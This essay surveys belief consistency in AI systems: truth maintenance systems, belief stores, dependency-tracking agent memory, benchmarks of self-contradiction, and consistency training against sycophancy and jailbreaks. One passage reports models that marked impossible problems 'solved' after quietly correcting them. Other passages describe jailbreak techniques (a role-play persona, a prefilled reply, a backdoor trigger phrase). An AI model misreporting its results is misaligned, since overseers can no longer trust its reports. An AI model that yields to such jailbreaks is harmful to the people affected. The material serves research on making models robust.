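The statements *p* and *not-p* contradict each other, so the system records {A1, A2} as a nogood. No label contains both A1 and A2, so the labels stay the same, and *r* still follows from A4 alone.

Four assumptions form 16 environments, including the empty one. The nogood rules out the four that contain both A1 and A2. The two largest that remain are {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}, which match the two maximal consistent subsets in Rescher and Manor's method. Both views of the valve are therefore still available, and the alarm has a battery in each. To switch between them, the operator only has to name a different environment. The system then checks whether that environment contains one of the environments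 in a statement's label.

The old proof that the alarm has no battery fails here even if the problem solver uses classical logic. "The valve is open or the alarm has no battery" follows from *p*, so its label is {A1}. Combining it with *not-p* requires {A1, A2}, which is a nogood, so "the alarm has no battery" gets an empty label. De Kleer concluded that the whole database need not be consistent, because the system can directly identify which statements a contradiction affects.

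To withdraw the register entry permanently, the staff can declare {A1} a nogood. This empties the labels of *p* and *q*, so the computer drops both the false entry and the conclusion drawn from it. At the second plant, a gauge also indicates that the tank is filling, so the label of *q* has two environments, {A1, A3} and {A5}, where A5 stands for the gauge. Withdrawing A1 removes only the first, so the computer still concludes that the tank is filling.

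Nogoods can also help to locate an error. Suppose the first plant gets a gauge, which shows that the tank is not filling. Then {A1, A3, A5} is also a nogood. Rejecting the register entry resolves both conflicts, but keeping it requires rejecting the inspector's note and either the rule or the gauge reading. If each of these four items is wrong 5% of the time, independently, the chance that the register entry is at fault rises from 50% to about 91%. Almeida and Casals see such dependency records as a forerunner of the kernel methods in belief revision theory.

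### SNeBR: letting the logic keep the records

In both designs, the problem solver has to report the premises of every inference, and the system records whatever it receives. Martins and Shapiro instead built dependency tracking into the logic, so their program, SNeBR, works out what each conclusion depends on from the rule of inference that produced it. SNeBR stores an origin set and a restriction set with every statement. The origin set contains the hypotheses used to derive the statement, and the restriction set lists the sets of hypotheses known to conflict with the origin set.

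SNeBR uses a relevance logic because classical logic can implicate hypotheses that had nothing to do with an error. From "the valve is open" and "the alarm has a battery", a classical reasoner can infer "the valve is open and the alarm has a battery", and from that it can infer "the valve is open" again. This second derivation used the alarm statement, so if the valve later turns out to be closed, the alarm statement will be listed among the possible sources of the error. SNeBR's logic allows the two statements to be joined, but marks the result so that the program can't split it again.

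When SNeBR detects the conflict about the valve, it adds the note to the restriction sets of the register entry and of "the tank fills". The alarm record shares no hypothesis with the conflict, so it doesn't change. From then on, the program blocks any inference that would need both the register and the note. Martins and Shapiro observe that a system based on classical logic should discard a contradiction as soon as it derives one, while theirs can keep reasoning in a store it has found to be inconsistent.

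SNeBR shows the user all the suspect hypotheses and lets the user choose which to give up. Shapiro later considered automating the choice with a principle from AGM theory, which is to remove the suspect whose loss takes the fewest other beliefs with it. In 1998 Shapiro knew of no working system that did this. In the valve example, the program would wrongly give up the inspector's note, which is true, because nothing depends on it, while the conclusion about the tank depends on the register. The more conclusions a program draws from a false entry, the less likely this principle is to remove it.

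### What the records cost

With *n* assumptions there are 2^*n* possible environments. De Kleer reported that the system was practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because small nogoods usually rule out most of the environments, and the system never has to list the ones ruled out. But nogoods don't reduce the number when the sources agree. Suppose a plant has 20 valves, and each valve has two separate records showing that it is open. "All 20 valves are open" follows from any choice of one record per valve, so its label contains 2^20 environments, or just over a million. Doyle's system would need only 41 justifications, two for each valve and one for the conclusion, but it would have to trace them whenever something changed.

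Deleting an inference is also harder than declaring an assumption bad. If the inference helped to establish a nogood, the system may have discarded larger nogoods as redundant. It now has to restore them, which can affect every label in the store. De Kleer advised against direct deletion and recommended attaching an extra assumption to any inference that someone might later want to withdraw.

The records must also be complete. If the problem solver used the register entry to conclude that the tank fills but reported only the rule, the label of *q* would be {A3}, and the conclusion would remain after the register entry was withdrawn. A missing link does not look like an error to someone inspecting the store.

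### Why a trained network cannot do this

A neural network has nothing like a label. Each training text slightly changes many weights, and later texts change the same weights again. Nobody can then look up which texts support the answer "valve V is open", or whether the claim that the tank is filling came from a gauge report or from someone who had assumed that the valve was open.

Suppose engineers alter the weights so that the model says that valve V is closed. It may still say that the tank is filling, because no stored link connects the two answers, and the engineers would find this error only if they thought to ask about the tank. They could instead retrain the model from scratch without the false text. That would withdraw the text and whatever came from it, provided no other text repeated the error, but they would have to pay for the whole training run again.

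A user can ask the model for its reasons, but the same weights generate that reply, and it might not describe what produced the first answer. Withdrawing evidence within a conversation is easier because the premise is still there as text. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines that case and treats editing facts in a model's weights as a separate but related problem.

### Putting a belief store around a language model

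Some researchers have stored beliefs outside the model instead of changing its parameters. In 2021 Nora Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers along with constraints between them, such as "if it is a bird, it has wings". When answers clash, a weighted MaxSAT solver changes some of them. Each answer has a weight based on the model's confidence, and each constraint has a weight too. The solver searches for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of changed answers and violated constraints. BeliefBank also includes some of its stored beliefs in later questions to the model. Together, the two methods made the system's answers more accurate and consistent in a controlled test.

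The solver can restore consistency by replacing a true answer with a false one. Suppose a model outputs that a penguin is a bird, with a weight of 9, and that a penguin cannot fly, with a weight of 4. Under a constraint with a weight of 5, if a penguin is a bird, it can fly. The solver overrules the second answer because it has the lowest weight of the three, and so concludes that penguins can fly. If the model's confidence in that answer had been slightly higher, with a weight of 6, the solver would have broken the false constraint instead.

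ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, works without hand-written constraints. It takes several candidate answers to each question, uses a second model to judge which of them are compatible, and gives the result to the same kind of solver. Its largest reported accuracy gain was 5 percentage points, for a model that answers questions about images. REFLEX, by Kassner and colleagues in 2023, also has the language model generate the reasons, which are statements that would support or undermine each possible answer. It links these statements in a graph and has a solver remove contradictions. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points but left overall accuracy about the same. The models in all three projects were much weaker than current ones.

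REFLEX comes closest to a truth maintenance system, since someone can follow its graph from an answer to the statements that support it. But the statements at the edge of the graph come from the model's weights and can't be traced further. BeliefBank has a similar gap because, as *MemShift* (2026) points out, its constraints connect beliefs to one another but not to the versions of the sources behind them. If a source proves unreliable, the constraints do not show which beliefs came from it.

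### Agents that remember why

The question has become practical again with AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and often keep notes between conversations. Those notes are explicit entries, so a program can attach reasons to them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, describe what happens when it doesn't:

1. An agent checks a software library before publishing it. The library uses a certain AI model, and the model is signed with a certain security key. Everything passes, and the agent notes that the library passed.
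2. Many conversations later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key.
3. Later still, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its note and publishes without checking again.

The note was true when the agent wrote it. A program that checked it against the news about the key would find no contradiction, because the note mentions only the library and the news mentions only the key. Only someone who knows that the library depends on the key can see the error.

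The proposed remedy, Tether, adds one field to each note about a check, listing the exact items that the result depended on. The agent's memory program fills it in at the time of the check, when that information is usually available. Before the agent reads a note, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything the result rests on has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, Tether presents the result as unsettled rather than false, and the agent has to check again. As in Doyle's design, each result has links to its direct premises and a label that can change, but Tether works out the label again at every reading.

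Wang and colleagues tested Tether in long simulated histories covering software, research and manufacturing. They counted how often the agent published an item that should have failed because one of the item's dependencies was faulty. The agent published 62% of these items when its memory held plain facts, and 0.3% when it used Tether. With Tether, it also needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every past result whenever anything failed was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

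More context was a poor substitute for the links. When the plain memory program and the agent could both see the entire store, the agent still published 25% of the faulty items. It had all the facts it needed, but it had to work out for itself which ones depended on which.

The result depends on recording the links between items correctly. In the main test, users stated what each item depended on in the same conversation as the check, and the memory program recorded 99.8% of the links correctly. When users gave that information in a separate conversation, the share of faulty items published rose from 0.3% to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Real users often spread information across conversations, so the higher range may be the better guide to ordinary use. Tether can also be too cautious. When a component has a newer version, Tether treats an old result as unsettled even if the old version is still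 fine, and the agent has to repeat the check every time it needs the result.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. It replaces "in" and "out" with four states, because an outdated memory can still be useful. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney address should no longer influence restaurant suggestions, but it still correctly answers a question about where the user lived before. The system marks the old address as superseded and follows the links to memories based on it, marking some as needing verification and others as purely historical.

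On a 300-question test, PACMI gave more correct answers than the alternatives. The evidence that following the links helps is weaker, because the increase in wrong answers without that step, from 3 to 11, was not statistically significant. The designers also supplied the links by hand, so the test did not cover the step that limited Tether.

After a system detects that a memory has lost its support, it still has to repair the memory. *MemShift* notes that databases and software build tools benefit from marking results as out of date because they can rebuild them deterministically. A language model that summarizes the corrected records again may also change other parts of the summary. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim, along with any unresolved checks. It also warns that rejecting everything with uncertified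 support can hold back useful updates.

These memories can record only reasons that appear in a document, a tool's output or a conversation. If the agent relied on something it learned in training, the memory can record that the model supplied the premise, but it can't trace the premise any further back.

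## How inconsistent are current language models?

Nobody can list what a language model learned in training, so researchers look for contradictions by asking it related questions and comparing the answers. The results depend heavily on the model and the test. In April 2026, one small model contradicted itself on more than a third of a set of logic questions. By November, the best models contradicted themselves on at most about 14% of a set of elementary tasks that the testers had picked because some models failed them.

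### Putting people in order of birth

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested 12 models on relations that have to be consistent with one another. In one test, they asked which person was born first for every pair of 20 historical figures, in both orders. If a model puts Ann before Bob, Bob before Carl and Carl before Ann, its three answers can't all be true. Lin and colleagues drew each answer as an arrow from one person to the other, so that such a contradiction forms a loop. Without needing to know the birth dates, they then estimated how many arrows they would have to reverse to remove every loop.

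For medieval figures, the scores correspond to about 28 reversals in 380 answers for OpenAI's o4-mini, 26 for GPT-4o and 18 for DeepSeek-R1. For recent celebrities such as Michael Jackson, the counts fall to seven, two and two, respectively. Models may reverse themselves more often on obscure people because they have not learned the dates firmly and produce a different one each time. Smaller models did far worse. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

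### The same question in other words

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested models on 350 short logic questions, each written in five forms. One question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. Another form replaces the rule with the logically equivalent "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". A third asks whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet. A model that gets the original right and another form wrong has contradicted itself. The last column below gives the share of questions on which this happened, calculated as the difference between the other two columns.

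| Model (tested April 2026) | Original right | All five forms right | Original right, another form wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 7.5% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 1.7% |

Changing a sentence to the passive voice rarely mattered, while reversed rules and stacked negatives caused many of the errors. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned at length before answering, it got all five forms right 85.4% of the time. The same setting did not improve GPT-5.4's overall score. With it, GPT-5.4 handled stacked negatives much better but answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", all of which had definite answers.

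People rarely ask questions with three negatives, so ordinary paraphrases are a more natural test. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier this way. GPT-4.1's result changed with the wording on 29.7% of short factual questions. Its overall score was nearly the same, 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% using its most common result across all wordings, because the gains happened to cancel the losses. On arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, the result changed on 15%.

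Newer models are generally more consistent. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark that artists can release a record in any year of their career. Among the 26 models tested, the more recent ones generally shifted their answers to high school statistics questions less. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three equivalent forms: act if the probability is above one third, act given that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often required higher confidence before taking the bet. In September 2026, this effect was largely absent in the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra.

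*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in autumn 2026, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The tasks are elementary, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and they come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right. On average, they got all 16 answers right (four attempts at each of the four variants) in 85.8% of groups. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would do this in only about 61% of groups (0.97^16), so the mistakes cluster in certain tasks, mostly ones with pictures.

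This test measures reliability and overstates self-contradiction, because a model that miscounts the same picture every time is wrong but consistent. If a model gives two conflicting answers to one question, at least one must be wrong, so these five models contradicted themselves in at most about 14% of the groups. Kelly and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the rate on everyday easy questions is probably lower.

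### Noticing a contradiction

A model has to be able to recognize contradictions before it can repair its own. Lin and colleagues gave models a list of positions on a map that could not all be right, and asked them either to work out where one object lay relative to another or to point out the inconsistency. In 380 trials, GPT-4o pointed it out 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. However, every trial contained a contradiction, so a model that always reported an inconsistency would have scored 100%.

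Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, paired 30 impossible mechanics problems with nearly identical solvable ones. In one impossible problem, the loads on a beam imply that its left end rises by 3.49 mm, but a gauge reading puts that end 2.84 mm down. The prompts gave no warning that a problem might be faulty. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven, and the small Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at mechanics does not fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems but solved fewer ordinary ones than Opus 4.8 (16 of 25, compared with 19).

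The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b appeared to succeed by rejecting ten impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the solvable twins, each time because the arithmetic was too hard to do by hand.

Some recent models spotted the contradiction and reported success anyway. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model solved a corrected problem and marked the original "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the warning in the rest of the reply.

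### Where the contradictions come from

The first cause is that the authors of the training text disagree. In a small experiment, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author. The experiment then went as follows:

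1. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without saying who wrote which.
2. The network generated new articles. Of these, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the kind who believed everything.
3. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could tell from the network's internal state which kind of author it was imitating, with 98% accuracy.
4. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

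The network had learned to keep each article consistent with its author, but nothing in its training made it keep the articles consistent with one another. If a chatbot retains some of this behavior, it may give one group's answer when a question is phrased the way that group would write it. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on such text to have its own belief about any given statement. Hofweber and colleagues argued that later training for truthfulness can change that.

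A second cause of inconsistency, which operates even when every author agrees, is that a model may learn the same fact separately in each form in which it appears. It would then have something like the compartments that philosophers have proposed for human minds. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) showed this by encoding the same English text in several vocabularies, so that "apple" was a different symbol in each. A model with eight vocabularies took about five times as many training steps to reach a given level of performance, although it could in principle have learned English once and reused it. Adding translations between the vocabularies often failed to help, even though the models quickly learned to translate.

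Howe and Wingate also invented 15,000 people and wrote facts about them as both short biographies and questions with answers. A model that learned facts in one format had around 0% accuracy when tested on them in the other. A model trained only on the biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in them, but a model trained on both formats could complete only 18.8%, because the question format took up most of its limited capacity.

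Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, found a similar problem across different kinds of text. They inserted 8,192 copies of each random string of symbols into either Wikipedia articles or children's stories. Models that had memorized a string in one kind of text completed it poorly in the other. The gap became small only after Zhou and Zhang also put at least 2,048 copies of many of the strings into the other kind of text, which would be impractical for real facts.

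These were small models memorizing artificial material, and Howe and Wingate accept that the problem may disappear in larger ones. It seems to persist to some extent. They cite work in which leading models, answering without a reasoning step, could not recall facts in one language when Wikipedia gives them only in another. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models trained mostly on English that often fail to express in other languages what they know. Failing to recall a fact is not in itself a contradiction, but it becomes one if the model guesses.

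The third cause is that developers usually judge answers one at a time. If a model tells one user that valve V is open and another that it is closed, a rater who knows the valve's state will mark one answer down, but a rater who doesn't may give both full marks for clarity. Rewarding correct answers therefore improves consistency only where the rater can recognize a correct answer.

Teaching a model more facts may not make it more consistent. Lin and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3 8B on the locations of US states, and its accuracy on those locations rose by 69 percentage points, to 96%. But its answers about whether one state lay north or east of another were no more consistent than before.

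### When the answers ought to differ

A chatbot asked in German whether a 17-year-old can buy beer may say yes, because that is legal in Germany, but it should say no when asked in American English. A test that compared the two languages would record a contradiction, and training the model to give the same answer in both would make it wrong for one of the users.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) strictly defines a contradiction within a single reply, and the definition also works between replies. The two claims must concern the same thing, under the same conditions, at the same time and measured in the same way. It must be impossible for both to be true, and the model must not have withdrawn either. The answers about beer don't contradict each other by this definition because they assume different conditions. A simple check is to write the unstated conditions into both answers and see if they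 still clash. It would also help users if the model stated these conditions itself, since a German speaker might be on holiday in Texas.

Assigned roles can also lead a model to contradict itself without making an error. A novelist may want one character to insist that vampires exist and another to deny it. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need the simulated people to disagree. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) describes models in general as playing characters whose traits depend partly on the prompt. But a role only excuses what the model says while playing it. A user who mentions an opinion has not asked the model to play someone who shares it, so sycophancy is still an error.

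A model should also answer differently when users supply different evidence, for example if one gives a gauge reading and another doesn't. Some of the framing effects may be defensible too. Smolin and Wilder point out that a cautious decision-maker could reasonably demand better odds for a bet. Faghih and colleagues accept that variety is often welcome in summaries and fiction.

### How far to trust the figures

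Some of the measured inconsistency is due to chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and an early choice can steer the rest of the answer. When Smolin and Wilder had two weaker models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the models' probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to start. A researcher therefore has to know how much answers vary under the same wording before attributing a difference to a change in wording.

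That baseline differs between models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs of identical survey questions, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), GPT-5's answers to 13 of 15 questions about bird flu agreed more closely across five reformulations than across 30 repeats of one prompt, so rewording apparently added no inconsistency there.

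Paraphrases can also change a question's meaning. People who checked Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases agreed that 92 to 98% of them had exactly the same meaning as the original question. If 5% are faulty, a set of five has a 23% chance of including at least one faulty paraphrase, though it won't always change the answer. Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with stricter judges and reached the same conclusions.

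Measuring inconsistency requires deciding whether two answers conflict. Comparing the wording doesn't work, because even answers to the same question almost never match exactly. *Ask Again* (2026) found that fewer than one in a thousand pairs of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity to the same question matched word for word. Most researchers use another language model as the judge, and its instructions may affect the count. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), for example, instructs its judge not to manufacture contradictions. When Kelly and colleagues had a second model audit the answers their judge had marked wrong, it found that about 3% might have been right. They report no similar audit of the answers marked right.

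Measured inconsistency also depends on how answers are scored. Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong dates count as agreement, and a right answer and a refusal to answer count as a conflict. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' moral judgments into logical statements and compares them two at a time, which would miss a contradiction that needs three statements, like the one about the Martian giraffes.

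Better consistency scores may also just reflect better knowledge. A model that is always right never contradicts itself, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) observes. The paper therefore proposes comparing methods only on pairs of answers with the same number correct. A model that is wrong in every language also agrees with itself perfectly, so *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it still gets right in another language.

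## How are models trained to agree with themselves across contexts?

Training that scores answers one at a time does little to discourage contradictions between answers. Pres and colleagues propose scoring related answers together as well.

### Scoring answers in groups

Their consistency function, φ, takes a set of related inputs and the model's outputs, and gives a higher score when the outputs fit together better. In the simplest version, a developer specifies a relation between inputs and a matching relation between outputs. The score is −1 if the first relation holds but the second does not, and 0 otherwise.

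A model's answers vary, so the training uses the average score, where agreement scores 0 and disagreement scores −1. Suppose two operators ask the model whether valve V is open. One says it is probably open, and the other says it is probably closed. The model answers "open" to the first operator 80% of the time and to the second 30% of the time. The two answers agree with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, so the average score is −0.62. A model that always answers "open" gets a perfect score of 0, whether or not the valve is open.

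Pres and colleagues describe three ways to use the score. Each combines it with an ordinary training goal *L*, such as imitating good answers or staying close to an earlier version of the model:

- **Hard constraint.** Developers maximize *L* among models whose average score is 0. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, which makes an all-or-nothing rule hard to enforce. In practice, a program checks the answers as the model produces them and discards those that clash.
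- **Penalty.** Developers maximize *L* + λ × (average score), where λ sets the cost of a contradiction. They can do this with reinforcement learning, using φ as the reward.
- **A set of consistent distributions.** A model gives each possible answer a probability, and some ways of assigning these probabilities satisfy the constraint. Developers look for the one closest to the model's current probabilities and pull the model toward it. The usual shortcut is to sample many answers, keep those that fit together and train the model on them.

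The relation can be an invariance, meaning the answer should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, suppose one user asks a model to confirm that the flavoring MSG is safe, and another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful. The model should tell both users the same thing, but a sycophantic model agrees with each.

The relation can also be logical compatibility, which means that answers to different questions must not contradict each other. If developers teach a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The claim about the last emperor is false, but researchers often use false claims to test whether a model infers the consequences of new information.

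### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method for the first kind of constraint. Irpan, Turner and colleagues, who later tested it at Google DeepMind, explain it with this example:

1. Ask the model a clean question, such as "What is 2+2?"
2. Record its answer, "4".
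3. Add a misleading cue to the question: "A math expert usually answers 5."
4. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the cue.

The recorded answer is a pseudo-label, an answer that a model produced and developers then use as a training target. In their version, Chua and colleagues don't check it against anything outside the model. If the model had answered "5" to the clean question, the training would teach it to keep answering "5" whatever the user suggested.

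Chua and colleagues picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever answer the user suggested.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now long-outdated model, on 10,000 such examples and as many ordinary instructions. They then measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favored that answer. For comparison, they gave another copy the same amount of training on its own answers to clean questions.

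| Cue | Before training | Trained on clean questions | Trained with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (the cue used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The figures are percentage points, except in the rows for "Are you sure?" and swapped options, which give the percentage of answers that changed. The training clearly helped against most cues the model had not practiced on, but it did not reduce the effect of option order or make answers more stable across ten paraphrases of the same question. Developers could not have trained against option order directly, because every list has some order, so there is no version without this cue for the model to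 copy. Learning to ignore users' suggestions apparently did not make the model consistent in general.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to four of Google's open Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfill a request it would normally refuse. One of their jailbreak prompts asks the model to play a cocky know-it-all who never turns down a question.

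For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the examples where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. This filter did check the targets against a standard from outside the model, because people had decided that refusal was the right answer. They point out that if the model didn't behave well on the plain requests, the same training could make it consistently unsafe.

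### Matching what happens inside the network

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way to an answer. The method works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the clean prompt and record its activations at every layer.
2. Run the model being trained on the prompt with the cue.
3. Compare the two sets of activations over the stretch of text with which both prompts end.
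4. Adjust the weights to reduce the average squared difference.

Training minimizes the average of ‖*h*(prompt with cue) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖² over all layers and all positions in the ending that the two prompts share, where *h* is the activations of the model being trained and *h*₀ is those of the original model. When Irpan and colleagues tried matching the activations at every position in the prompt, training became unstable.

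This method uses the original model's internal state as its target, rather than an answer. Nobody can check directly whether that state is correct. Developers can check only that it leads to good answers on clean prompts.

Before training anything, the researchers tested the idea by copying the clean activations into a small Gemma model as it processed a prompt with a cue. The share of answers that resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the share only to 65%.

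The table gives results for two larger models, each trained separately for sycophancy and for jailbreaks:

| Model and measure | Before | Copying answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | | | |
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| General knowledge, after sycophancy training | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Complies with disguised harmful requests | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
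| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| General knowledge, after sycophancy training | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Both methods reduced sycophancy considerably in Gemma but made little difference to Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with. Copying answers worked far better against jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this, but they did not try it. The refusal test used only 105 requests, all chosen because they look suspicious, so ordinary users would get fewer refusals.

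The usual alternative is to train on a fixed set of good answers, which can go out of date. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy using old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its general knowledge score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak tests, answers from the more recent Gemini 2.0 Flash caused no comparable harm. The model trained on them complied with more harmful requests than one trained on its own answers (11.2% vs. 2.9%), but it also answered more harmless ones (87.5% vs. 73.1%). A model's own fresh answers are therefore much better than very old ones, but not clearly better than fairly recent ones.

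The two methods also change a model in different ways. In a small Gemma model, copying answers made the activations on the clean prompt and the prompt with the cue less alike, even as the model's answers became more alike. A model can therefore give consistent answers without processing the prompts in similar ways.

### Other layers and other kinds of pressure

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which determines how much each word draws on earlier words, and an MLP, which processes the result. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep one part or the other the same whether or not the prompt contained a cue. Across five open models, matching attention left about 2% of the original effect of a sycophantic cue, and matching the MLP left 19%. Both methods reduced the effect substantially more than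 copying answers did.

They then tried four kinds of pressure that earlier work had not covered:

| Pressure on the model | Copying answers | Matching internal states |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts about someone like Hitler leads the model to speak as that person | Stopped it | Mixed results |
| An attacker writes the first words of the reply, such as "Yes, absolutely" | Stopped it | No useful effect |
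| The user keeps rejecting the model's work, and its replies come to resemble distress | Nearly stopped it | Made it worse |
| A phrase from earlier training sets off harmful behavior | Nearly stopped it | Not reported |

Training a model to have the same internal states with and without an attack cannot work when the attacker writes the start of the reply. The prompt before that point is identical in both cases, so there is no difference for training to remove.

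Training against one pressure sometimes helped with another. In Gemma 3 27B, training the model to copy answers on jailbreak examples cut the effect of sycophantic cues by 58%, although the training included no such cues. But after training to stay calm when users rejected its work, the same model complied with 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%. It had learned to keep helping under pressure, as it should on a frustrating task, but it did so for dangerous requests too.

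These transfer results come from one model, and Gautam and colleagues chose the most successful training runs to test. The jailbreak training in this experiment did not reduce jailbreaks. The model complied with 49% of harmful requests before training and 51% after. Irpan and colleagues had cut the rate from 76% to 11% with the same general method and the same model, so the benefit seems to depend a good deal on the examples and settings.

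### Training on what a statement implies

None of these methods helps engineers who have changed a model to say that valve V is closed and find it still saying that the tank is filling. For that, the model has to learn what follows from the change. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use the model itself to work this out:

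1. Start with a statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model.
2. Have the model write further statements that follow from it and others that contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that each statement is true.
4. Go through every way of marking the statements true or false, discard the inconsistent ones and choose the most probable of the rest.
5. Train the model on the statements marked true.

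Suppose the model has written "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" and gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.3 to an implication, "The UK is famous for country music", and 0.9 to a contradiction, "Country music originated in the United States." (The probabilities are invented for illustration.) If the original statement is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false. If it is false, the other two can be either. That leaves five of the eight combinations:

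| Original statement | Implication | Contradiction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 |
| false | true | true | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 |
| false | true | false | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012 |
| false | false | true | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 |
| false | false | false | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028 |

The method selects the fourth row, so the model trains on the claim about the United States. Taken alone, the original statement looked more likely true than false, but comparing it with neighboring statements revealed the mistake. BeliefBank resolves contradictions in much the same way, except that here the result changes the model's weights.

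Multiplying the probabilities treats the model's judgments as independent, although they all come from the same weights. If the model assigns a statement a probability of 0.9, six implications with probabilities of 0.4 each are enough to overturn it. If one misconception affects all six, the method counts it six times.

The model writes and judges the implications itself, even when developers take the first statement from a trusted source and hold it fixed as true. If the first statement also comes from the model, nothing outside the model checks any of these steps. Akyürek and colleagues examined a sample of 100 generated implications and contradictions and found 74 valid. After the model double-checked the sample, 33 remained, of which 27 were valid.

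They tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. In one test it had to judge whether claims about people, places and things were true:

| Training, with no outside answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a prompt with four examples) | 71.7% |
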